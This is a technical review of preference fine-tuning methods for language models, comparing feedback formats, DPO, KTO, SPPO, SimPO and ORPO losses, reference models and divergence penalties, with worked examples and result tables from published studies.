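In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had four people and GPT-3.5-Turbo choose the better of two answers, or call them equal, in 500 comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with the majority view of three of the people 60.5% of the time, almost as often as the fourth person did (62.7%). Both figures count half a point when only one side called a tie.

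GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to current AI labellers. The low figure for the fourth person is still informative, because people do not reliably agree even with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use stored information about them, ten participants repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%.

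An AI labeller can match a person's choices more often than that person's repeated choices match each other. If a person picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, two of their choices on the same pair match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while a labeller that always names the favourite matches a single choice 80% of the time. An agreement rate of 60% looks much better against that maximum of 80% than against 100%.

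The people giving feedback can also come from different groups. Developers have mostly recruited paid workers through crowdsourcing sites and contractors, according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting labels from ordinary chatbot users, with a built-in quality check.

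Measuring how a policy changes when AI labels replace human ones requires two training runs with different labellers but the same prompts, answers, format and pair-building rule. Agreement rates do not measure this change.

### Ratings against choices

The feedback format affects the verdict even when the labeller stays the same. Bansal and colleagues collected both direct choices between pairs of answers and ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers. They then compared the direct choice in each pair with the answer that had the higher rating.

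| Rating and direct choice | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time, which is less serious than it sounds because most of the disagreements involve a tie. The conflict is still large when both formats yield a winner, with the winners differing in 34% of cases for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The inconsistent pairs tended to contain answers of similar quality, and the labellers' explanations suggest that they weighed qualities differently in the two formats.

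To see whether this matters for training, the team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from the same language model, and people chose between these picks and answers from an older OpenAI model. The language model won 33.9% of the time alone, 39.2% with the ratings model and 45.1% with the choices model. When people rated the answers instead of choosing between them, the ratings model did better, improving the win rate by 5 points compared with 4.3 for the choices model.

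The second gap is too small to show that ratings are better, but a test based on choices clearly favoured the model trained on choices. The 24,600 ratings cost $150 and the 46,500 comparisons cost $600, so the result might have been different at equal cost. The reward models also used different losses, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern, which persisted when the team converted the ratings into pairs.

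### The pairs inside a ranking

A labeller who ranks K answers produces K(K−1)/2 pairs. Each answer is paired with K−1 others, and dividing by 2 avoids counting every pair twice. Four answers give 6 pairs, five give 10 and nine give 36.

Pairs taken from the same ranking are not independent. If A ranks above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds no information. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs but has only 362,880 possible orders, whereas 36 separate yes-or-no labels could come out in about 69 billion ways. The ranking therefore carries at most as much information as 18 or 19 separate labels. One mistake can also affect several pairs. A labeller who accidentally puts the best of nine answers last gets eight pairs wrong.

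When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all of InstructGPT's comparison pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They then kept all pairs from a ranking together in one training step and averaged their losses. Averaging also stops a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge each pair from five answers separately, so one wrong judgement affected only one label. "Ten pairs per prompt" would describe both this procedure and a ranking of five answers.

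When several people rank the same answers, someone also has to choose a rule for combining the rankings. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 rankings of three answers:

| Number of people | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Each of the three answers wins under a different reasonable voting rule. The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, and the ranked pairs rule drops the narrowest one, so B wins.

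A developer who pools all the pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry reward model has also chosen a rule. An answer's Borda points equal the number of pairs it wins, and when everyone ranks every answer, the Bradley–Terry scores put the answers in the same order, so C would rank first.

### Single labels and KTO

Many products collect a thumbs up or down on one answer, which DPO cannot use directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such labels and named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people perceive gains and losses. Let r be log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), the implicit reward without the factor β, and let z₀ be the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. The loss for one answer is

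λ₊ × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if the label is good

λ₋ × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) if the label is bad

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ can compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. With both set to 1, every answer starts with a loss of 0.5, because r and z₀ are zero. If training doubles the probability of a good answer, r rises to 0.69, and with β = 0.1 and z₀ still near zero, the loss falls to 0.48. If z₀ has also risen to 0.69, the loss stays at 0.5. To lower the loss, a good answer's probability therefore has to rise by more than the policy's general drift from the reference model. Computing z₀ exactly would require slow sampling, so the team estimated it in each batch by matching prompts with answers to other prompts.

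To compare KTO with DPO on existing datasets, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into a good answer and a bad one. Here is what "the same data" then means for 1,000 pairs, if a batch holds 32 training examples:

| | DPO | KTO, both answers | KTO, one answer per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgements collected | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers used in training | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
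| Training examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Updates in one pass | about 31 | about 63 | about 31 |

No version of the KTO data matches DPO in every row. Training KTO on both answers to each prompt uses the same text as DPO but takes twice as many updates. Keeping only one answer per prompt makes the number of updates equal but halves the text. If people labelled each answer separately, the number of judgements would also differ, because 2,000 labels would take 2,000 judgements.

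Ethayarajh and colleagues tested both versions on a 7-billion-parameter model with UltraFeedback. DPO scored 40.0% on GSM8K, compared with 53.5% for KTO with both answers and 50.0% for KTO with one answer per prompt. Extra updates therefore do not explain most of KTO's lead. Both methods used DPO's default learning rate, which probably did not favour KTO, because the team recommends a rate two to ten times higher for it. On a second dataset, OpenAssistant, using one answer per prompt cut KTO's training data by 72%. The resulting model won 63.1% of comparisons with reference answers, compared with 60.0% for the DPO model, a gap well within the margin of error.

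These tests still don't show how well KTO works with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The rule assumes that every winner is good and every loser bad, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call naive. Both answers in a pair may be excellent, or both terrible. Even with one answer per prompt, the label comes from a comparison with a second answer that is left out of KTO's training data, whereas a user who presses thumbs up usually sees only one answer.

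Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO's tolerance of bad labels may partly explain its results. When an answer labelled good has become very improbable, its influence on KTO's updates shrinks towards zero. DPO gives more weight to pairs with such an answer, so a mislabelled pair can keep influencing the policy. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore answers that are correctly labelled but hard to learn.

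### The format does not determine the loss

KTO has a pointwise loss, which pushes each answer's score separately, yet these experiments trained it on pairs. DPO has a pairwise loss and often trains on data that began as ratings. The format and the loss therefore need separate entries:

| Judgements collected as | Pairwise loss | Pointwise loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | DPO on labelled pairs | SPPO, or KTO on split pairs |
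| Ratings or thumbs | DPO on pairs built from ratings | KTO on single labels |

SPPO is in the pointwise column even though PairRM compares answers in pairs. For each answer it keeps, SPPO estimates the answer's win rate against the policy's samples and minimises

(log(π(y|x)/πₜ(y|x)) − η × (win rate − 1/2))²

where πₜ is the policy at the start of the round and η sets the step size. An answer that wins half the time should keep its probability.

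The difference between SPPO and DPO is easiest to see on a single pair whose label is certain. If a and b are the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser, DPO's loss is −log σ(a − b), and SPPO's, after rescaling, is (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)². When a is 0.5 and b is −0.5, DPO's loss is 0.31 and SPPO's is zero. When a is −2 and b is −3 for the same pair and label, both answers have become less probable. The gap is still 1, so DPO's loss remains 0.31, but SPPO's rises to 12.5.

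Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with iterative DPO, using PairRM and the same rule for selecting answers for both. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a fixed set of reference answers. On its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers, SPPO reached 28.5% and their own DPO runs reached at most 24.2%.

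SPPO and DPO differed in their labels as well as their losses. SPPO used win rates that PairRM had estimated from five answers, while DPO used only which answer won. When the team estimated win rates from just the two selected answers, SPPO still scored 28.3%, so the additional comparisons hardly mattered on this measure. But even these win rates reflected how confident PairRM was, and DPO's labels did not. SPPO's lead may therefore come from the loss, the richer labels or both.

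### The same method on different data

Data can change results considerably when the method stays fixed. Djuhera and colleagues ran DPO with constant training settings on five public datasets and eight models, and averaged the scores over 14 benchmarks. Three of the models show the range:

| Preference dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | SmolLM-3-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 46.6 |
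| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 50.9 |
| ORPO (named after the method) | 52.1 | 58.5 | 45.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 49.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 46.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 45.9 |

On Llama, DPO added nearly four points with TuluDPO and almost nothing with Code-Preference-Pairs. On SmolLM, three of the five datasets made the model slightly worse. TuluDPO was the best dataset for all eight models, but the order of the others varied across models. Averages also hide specialisation. Code-Preference-Pairs gave Llama its best score on HumanEval, a programming test, and its worst on a set of science questions.

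The datasets differ in size, prompts, answers and labels, so the study can show that data matters but not which part of it matters. A check with a separate reward model suggests that label quality may be involved. In four of the datasets, that model scored the labelled winner above the loser in only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model makes mistakes too, so this does not mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong.

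Djuhera and colleagues used these scores, along with ratings of prompt quality and task types, to build a mixture called UltraMix. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and raised Llama's average to 56.0. They revised the mixture twice after seeing where it fell short on the same benchmarks, so part of its lead may come from being fitted to them.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, isolated the pair-building rule. They sampled 200 answers to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them all with one reward model. From the same scored answers they built different sets of pairs, and they ran DPO on each set with the same settings. The results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

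| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before DPO) | None | 23.8% |
| Highest score | Lowest score | 43.1% |
| Highest score | Two standard deviations below the mean | 48.1% |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | One standard deviation above the mean | 34.6% |

Changing only the rejected answer raised the win rate by five points. The change in the rejected answer is smaller than it may sound, because an answer two standard deviations below the mean is roughly the fifth worst of 200 if the scores follow a normal distribution. With 400 samples the gap was seven points, and the pattern held in most cases across the four models tested, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

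Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. They also argue mathematically that very large score gaps weaken the training signal. But that argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only implicit rewards, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory. A plausible explanation is that the worst answers are broken in obvious ways and teach the policy little about the mistakes it usually makes. Pairs of answers that are too similar have the opposite problem, as the 34.6% shows.

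The rule for building pairs needs to include the number of samples, because pairing the best sample with the worst gave 45.2% with the usual five samples, 43.1% with 200 and 42.0% with 400.

### What to record about feedback

A table should give each of the four parts its own column. Here are the entries for four of the runs described above:

| Run | Source of judgements | Format | Author of answers | Rule for training examples |
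| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPPO | PairRM, trained on a mix of human and AI labels | Estimated chance of winning each comparison | Current policy, 5 per prompt | Highest- and lowest-scoring answers, each with its win rate |
| KTO on UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Ratings | Various language models | Pairs built from ratings, each split into a good and a bad answer |
| DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 48.1% | ArmoRM, a reward model | Score for each answer | Starting checkpoint, 200 per prompt | Highest score against two standard deviations below the mean |
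| Reward model trained on choices | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Choice between two answers, asked in both orders | Alpaca-7B, 5 per prompt | All pairs except ties; a choice that changes with the order counts as a tie |

The numbers of prompts, judgements and training examples also need separate entries. A dataset of 10,000 pairs may come from 10,000 separate judgements or from fewer than 300 rankings of nine answers.

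## The starting checkpoint and the reference model

Two training runs can use the same preference pairs but start from different models. This is easy to overlook in standard DPO, which uses the SFT model as the starting checkpoint and a frozen copy of it as the reference model π₀ in the loss. The starting checkpoint determines what the policy can do before preference training, while the reference model determines how the loss scores each answer. A developer can change either one alone, or merge SFT into the preference loss instead of running it first.

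### Two losses without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed this loss for one pair:

−log σ( (β/|y₁|) log π(y₁|x) − (β/|y₂|) log π(y₂|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, so an answer's score is β times its average log-probability per token. The constant γ is the target margin by which the winner's score should exceed the loser's. Suppose the warm answer won and has an average log-probability of −1.0, against −1.2 for the blunt one. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the scores are −2.0 and −2.4. The gap of 0.4 is smaller than the margin, and the loss is 1.04, compared with 0.51 without the margin.

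Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, wanted to remove the separate SFT stage as well. They trained a small model only on the winning answers in a preference dataset and found that the losing answers became more probable too, since nothing in the SFT loss pushes them down. Their remedy was to add a preference term to the SFT loss. If p(y|x) is π(y|x) to the power 1/|y|, a kind of average probability per token, the ORPO loss is

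−log p(y₁|x) − λ log σ( log[p(y₁|x)/(1 − p(y₁|x))] − log[p(y₂|x)/(1 − p(y₂|x))] )

The first term is the SFT loss on the winner. The second compares the odds of the two answers, and λ sets its weight. If p is 0.5 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser, the SFT term is 0.69 and the preference term is 0.51 before weighting. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models, so the SFT term would make up most of the loss in this example.

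Both methods lack a reference model, meaning that no second model appears in the loss. Both still need a starting checkpoint, and Meng and colleagues start SimPO and DPO alike from an SFT model. Leaving out the reference model cut their run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%. They add that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if developers computed the reference model's probabilities in a separate pass.

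### A uniform reference

Gorbatovski and colleagues remark in a footnote that SimPO can be treated as having a uniform reference model. To see why, let π₀ choose every token at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. An answer then has a reference log-probability of −|y| log V. Dividing DPO's log-probability ratio by the answer's length gives

(1/|y|) log π(y|x) + log V

The log V term is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves the SimPO loss without its margin. Without the division by length, the reference would contribute β(|y₁| − |y₂|) log V to the gap, which favours whichever answer is longer.

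A different uniform reference gives every answer the same probability, whatever its length. It cancels from the ordinary DPO loss, leaving β log π(y₁|x) − β log π(y₂|x) inside σ. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) proved that this loss corresponds to maximising the expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The entropy term discourages the policy from becoming too certain, but it doesn't keep the policy near the SFT model, because a model that writes random text would maximise it.

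SimPO nevertheless stays fairly close to its starting checkpoint. Meng and colleagues measured a reasonably small KL divergence, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of language models to keep what they know. They did not test these separately, but the effect of the learning rate is easy to estimate. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' SimPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model, one pass through the data took about 480 updates, and the learning rate fell from 0.0000006 towards zero. Their optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so no weight could move by much more than 0.00014 in total. The model's answers could still change a lot, even with such small changes in the weights. Meng and colleagues warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the policy degenerates.

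### Removing only the reference

SimPO often beats DPO, but this doesn't show that a reference model is useless, because SimPO also adds length division and a margin. Meng and colleagues removed these additions one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

| Loss | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- |
| DPO | 15.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% |
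| SimPO without length division | 11.9% |

Without length division, SimPO performs worse than DPO and produces long, repetitive answers. Liu, Liu and Cohan ran a cleaner test on a similar Mistral model by removing the reference from DPO without adding anything. With the best β for each loss, the win rate fell from 16.3% to 12.8% and the answers became about twice as long. This is likely because long answers have low log-probabilities under both the policy and the reference, so DPO's ratio cancels much of the effect of length. A loss without a reference needs another way to offset that effect, and SimPO uses length division.

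### One stage or two

The original evaluation of ORPO compared models that differed in several ways at once. On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral model trained with ORPO won 11.3% of comparisons, against 11.0% for Zephyr, a DPO model built from the same pretrained Mistral. The standard errors were about one point each. Zephyr had also gone through SFT on a separate dataset. Liu, Liu and Cohan later started from Zephyr's SFT checkpoint and raised DPO's length-controlled win rate to 16.3% by choosing a smaller β. ORPO had scored 14.7% in a comparable setting.

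Hong and colleagues trained their own baselines on Llama 2 but could not evaluate the text that the SFT and DPO models produced. They take this as evidence that ORPO can learn from little data. But unusable output from a standard method is at least as likely to mean that something went wrong in the run.

Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the stages on Llama 3.1 8B. They used only UltraFeedback and trained the SFT model on its winning answers, so the two-stage runs had no extra data. The one-stage runs could take two passes over the data, which kept the training budgets similar. Arena-Hard, in the last column, is a set of 500 difficult technical requests.

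| Starting checkpoint | Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | ORPO with its SFT term | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT model | ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT model | ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT model | DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

Giving ORPO a separate SFT stage and dropping the SFT term from its loss raised its win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, level with DPO within the margin of error. DPO was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. Adding the stage but keeping the SFT term gave a win rate of only 13.4%. The team did not test the remaining combination, the preference term alone on the pretrained model.

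The team suspected beforehand that the SFT term was redundant. The reason is easiest to see in ASFT, a pointwise relative of ORPO. Its preference term is −log σ(o₁) − log σ(−o₂), where o is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Since σ(o) is just p, this equals −log p(y₁|x) − log(1 − p(y₂|x)), and the first part is already the SFT loss. ORPO's preference term contains the same two parts plus a correction. The same change raised ASFT from 14.5% to 16.4%, a smaller gain than ORPO's.

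Two details make the size of ORPO's gain uncertain. One-stage ORPO did best at the highest learning rate and the highest λ in the search, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap. Meng and colleagues also report that ORPO with its SFT term does better from an SFT checkpoint than from a pretrained model, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found that it did slightly worse from an SFT checkpoint. The SFT data may explain the disagreement, because Meng and colleagues' SFT model had been trained on UltraChat, a separate set of conversations, which added new information.

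### Eight losses from the same kind of start

Gorbatovski and colleagues then tested eight losses using the same two stages, SFT on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback. They added a coefficient β to ORPO and ASFT that multiplies the log-odds. Setting β to 1 gives the original preference terms, and since these contain no reference model, β only scales the preference signal. Tuning β raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate by 3.5 points with ORPO and 8.3 with ASFT. On a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model, it added 7 points for ORPO and 43 for ASFT, so much of ASFT's apparent weakness on that task came from the lack of a tunable β.

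The search grid differed between losses. The β values had to suit the scale of each score, so they ran from 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO and from 0.05 to 2 for ORPO. There were usually four learning rates, but SimPO had only one at 8 billion parameters, and the Llama models had three for DPO and for IPO, a variant that replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error.

| Loss | Type | Reference model in the loss | Win rate, 3B | Win rate, 8B |
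| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Pairwise | Yes | 11.4% | 26.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | Yes | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | No | 10.6% | 27.7% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | No | 10.7% | 28.3% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Yes | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | Yes | 10.3% | 23.2% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Yes | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | No | 10.6% | 20.8% |

At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average. Among the four pairwise losses, using a reference model made almost no difference. But the team found that losses with a reference model were less likely to deteriorate at bad settings, so a reference model may make tuning easier without raising the best score.

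To test the pairwise lead, the team compared it with the gaps from all 70 ways of dividing the eight losses into two groups of four. The actual division gave the largest gap, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can give. That division also gave the largest gap on the uncontrolled win rate, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10. All four measurements come from the same eight models, so they are weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be.

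The 3-billion-parameter results are mixed. The average gap was half a point in length-controlled win rate (p = 0.057) and practically zero on MT-Bench (p = 0.44), although the other two measures again had p-values of 0.014. On the summarisation task, seven of the eight loss functions had win rates above 90%, and APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, scored highest.

A comparison of pairwise and pointwise methods can hide other differences between the two groups. The grouping also isn't entirely clean, because Cal-DPO includes a DPO-like pairwise term alongside its pointwise ones. The best evidence therefore comes from losses that share a score. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds and ended more than seven points apart at 8 billion parameters. The team also took two scores from other papers and put each into a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On maths problems with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pairwise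 versions averaged 31.6% and 28.4%, against 29.2% and 27.5% for the pointwise ones. At 7 billion parameters, the differences were only 0.2 and 0.3 points. On Mistral 7B, as on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, every pairwise loss did better than every pointwise one.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to the average score of all the answers to a prompt. Adding the same amount to the winner's and the loser's scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to move these averages, which doesn't help to rank the answers. The difference should appear on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and neither type of loss does well on very hard ones. In a simulation with tiny networks, all the losses did equally well when the data had no prompt-wide shifts in score. When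 the data had such shifts, pairwise losses did better at intermediate network sizes, but not in larger networks.

The simulation makes the explanation plausible, but the team decided which real tasks were "intermediate" after seeing where the gap appeared. A prediction for a new model and dataset would be a stronger test. The study also covers only fixed sets of pairs, and an AI judge scored the chat results. The team picked each loss's best setting on the same benchmark it used to compare the losses, which favours lucky runs. Averaging each loss's three best settings moves ORPO from first to last among the pairwise losses, at 25.7%, but still leaves it ahead of every pointwise loss.

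The amount of SFT data also affected the ranking. The team trained SFT models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat and applied each loss to all of them. About 10%, or 21,000 conversations, was enough to reach at least 95% of the full-data score. With 5% or less, DPO and IPO did best. ASFT trailed ORPO and SimPO by about seven points with the full data but overtook them at 3%. So describing a starting checkpoint only as "after SFT" isn't enough to compare losses.

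### Base and instruct starts

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO variants from both base and instruct checkpoints. A base model is normally a pretrained model with no further training, but in many preference-optimisation papers a "base" start means that the researchers first ran SFT on such a model themselves. An "instruct" start is a finished assistant released by its developer. Meng and colleagues call their instruct models SFT models for simplicity, but note that the developers may already have put them through full RLHF.

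Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, used the same two kinds of start as Meng and colleagues, and tuned DPO and SimPO for each. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Study and model | Start | Before | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Base plus SFT | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
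| Pan and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Base plus SFT | 6.1% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Pan and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Instruct | 19.0% | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| Pan and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | Base plus SFT | 18.6% | 24.8% | 34.7% |
| Pan and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruct | 31.2% | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The starting checkpoint can affect scores more than the choice of loss. Both Llama instruct models scored higher before any further training than their base counterparts did after DPO or SimPO. The starting checkpoint can also change how the methods rank. In Pan and colleagues' results, SimPO led clearly when training started from the base models but fell slightly behind DPO when it started from the instruct models.

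Both studies changed the preference data along with the starting checkpoint, so either change could have reversed the order. The researchers trained the base models on UltraFeedback's original answers, but for the instruct models they sampled new answers from the instruct model and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. Pan and colleagues point out that the preferred and rejected answers differ less in length in the new data, which leaves less for SimPO's division by length to correct. Training the instruct models on the original pairs would show which change was responsible.

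### A new reference for the same start

Pan and colleagues' method, Pre-DPO, keeps the starting checkpoint and the preference pairs but replaces the reference model. It first trains the SFT model with DPO or SimPO. It then runs DPO on the original SFT model, rather than continuing to train the first policy, and uses that policy as the reference model π₀.

A changed reference matters because it sets how strongly each pair influences an update. In DPO that weight is

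w = σ( β log(π₀(y₁|x)/π₀(y₂|x)) − β log(π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x)) )

When the policy and the reference start out identical, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Suppose instead that the first run increased the winner's lead in log-probability by 20. With β = 0.05, the pair starts the second run with a weight of 0.73. If the first run reduced the lead by 20, the weight is 0.27. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned.

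Pre-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by an average of 2.5 points across four starting models and two kinds of first run. It takes twice the training, so Pan and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO for two passes on the Llama models. Starting from the instruct model, two passes of DPO reached 35.2% and Pre-DPO reached 39.3%. Starting from the base model, they reached 11.0% and 12.5%. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. When the team split the preference data in half and repeated the experiment on another model, Pre-DPO added 2.3 points on one half and 0.2 on the other.

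The reference was also not the only difference, because the team tuned β and the learning rate for every run. For the Qwen base start, the best β was 0.005 with the usual reference and 0.2 with the new one. Tuning each reference separately is fair, but it doesn't show how the new reference would perform with the usual reference's settings.

Liu, Liu and Cohan went further and used other developers' models as references. They ran DPO on two SFT models and reported the best result over several values of β:

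| Starting checkpoint | Before | Own SFT model as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 7.6% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tulu 2 7B, built on Llama 2 | 8.5% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

The Llama 3 model was by far the strongest reference, scoring 34.4% itself, but it did not help the Mistral policy. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that a reference has to resemble the policy, since each policy did best with a reference from its own model family. Two policies and two outside references are not much evidence for a rule, and the Tulu model gained less than a point. The Mistral gain is large, but it relied on a reference that already scored 20.6% before the experiment and whose probabilities brought in information from its developer's training that the ordinary DPO run never had.

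Developers can also update the reference during training. The survey calls such methods dynamic-reference DPO. Some refresh π₀ while the policy trains, and others replace it between stages. Each time the current policy becomes the new reference, all implicit rewards return to zero and the policy can move away again. The same β therefore limits the total distance from the starting checkpoint less than it would with a fixed reference.

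### What to record about the two models

The survey lists ORPO twice, once among methods that merge SFT with preference training and once among methods without a reference model. Both entries are correct, and a comparison table needs a separate column for each fact. It should also name the starting checkpoint and the data used for its SFT:

| Run | Starting checkpoint | Earlier SFT data | Reference model | Reference updated? | SFT merged into the loss? |
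| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meng and colleagues, DPO | Llama 3 8B after SFT | UltraChat | Starting checkpoint | No | No |
| Meng and colleagues, SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Undisclosed | None | – | No |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, one-stage ORPO | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | None | None | – | Yes, on UltraFeedback's winners |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, two-stage ORPO, 24.1% | Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | UltraFeedback's winners | None | – | No |
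| Pan and colleagues, Pre-DPO | Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | UltraChat | The same checkpoint after DPO | No | No |

The table should also report the learning rate and the number of updates for a run without a reference model, because no term in the loss measures how far the policy has moved from its starting checkpoint. One-stage ORPO did best at a learning rate 20 times that of the two-stage version.

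## The divergence penalty and its strength

A divergence penalty measures the difference between the policy and the reference model as a single number, and β sets how much reward the policy loses per unit of divergence. Papers use different divergences, estimate them in different ways, and use β for quantities that can differ a thousandfold. Readers therefore cannot tell from a table entry such as "KL penalty, β = 0.1" how strongly the penalty constrained the policy.

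### Four ways to measure the difference

In the formulas below, π is the policy's probability for an answer, π₀ is the reference model's, m is the average of the two, and the sums run over all possible answers to a prompt. The last two columns give each formula's value when an answer's probability rises from 1% under the reference model to 20% under the policy, and when it falls from 20% to 1%. In both cases, the other answers keep their relative proportions.

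| Divergence | Formula | 1% rises to 20% | 20% falls to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | Σ π log(π/π₀) | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Forward KL | Σ π₀ log(π₀/π) | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Jensen–Shannon | Σ [π log(π/m) + π₀ log(π₀/m)] | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Chi-squared | Σ (π − π₀)²/π₀ | 3.65 | 0.23 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because β can rescale any of the formulas.

Reverse KL is the penalty in the standard RLHF objective. It averages over the policy's own answers, so it mainly penalises the policy for giving answers that the reference model rarely gives. It penalises dropped answers only lightly. Dropping an answer that the reference model gives 20% of the time can add as little as 0.22 to the penalty. A policy can therefore concentrate on a few high-scoring answers, which is called mode-seeking behaviour. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and becomes infinite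 if the policy drops any of them, so it keeps the policy spread out.

Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the two changes the same penalty. In this form it never exceeds 1.39, so once a policy has moved far from the reference model, moving further adds little to the penalty. Chi-squared divergence gives the largest penalty when a rare answer becomes common. Its penalty for the first change is 16 times its penalty for the second, compared with 2.4 times for reverse KL.

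The constants in these formulas also vary between papers. The formulas above follow *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) puts a factor of ½ in front of the chi-squared formula, so the same β gives half the penalty.

### Reward scale and β

Suppose the reference model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With reverse KL and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward, which gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing by their sum, 2.793, gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

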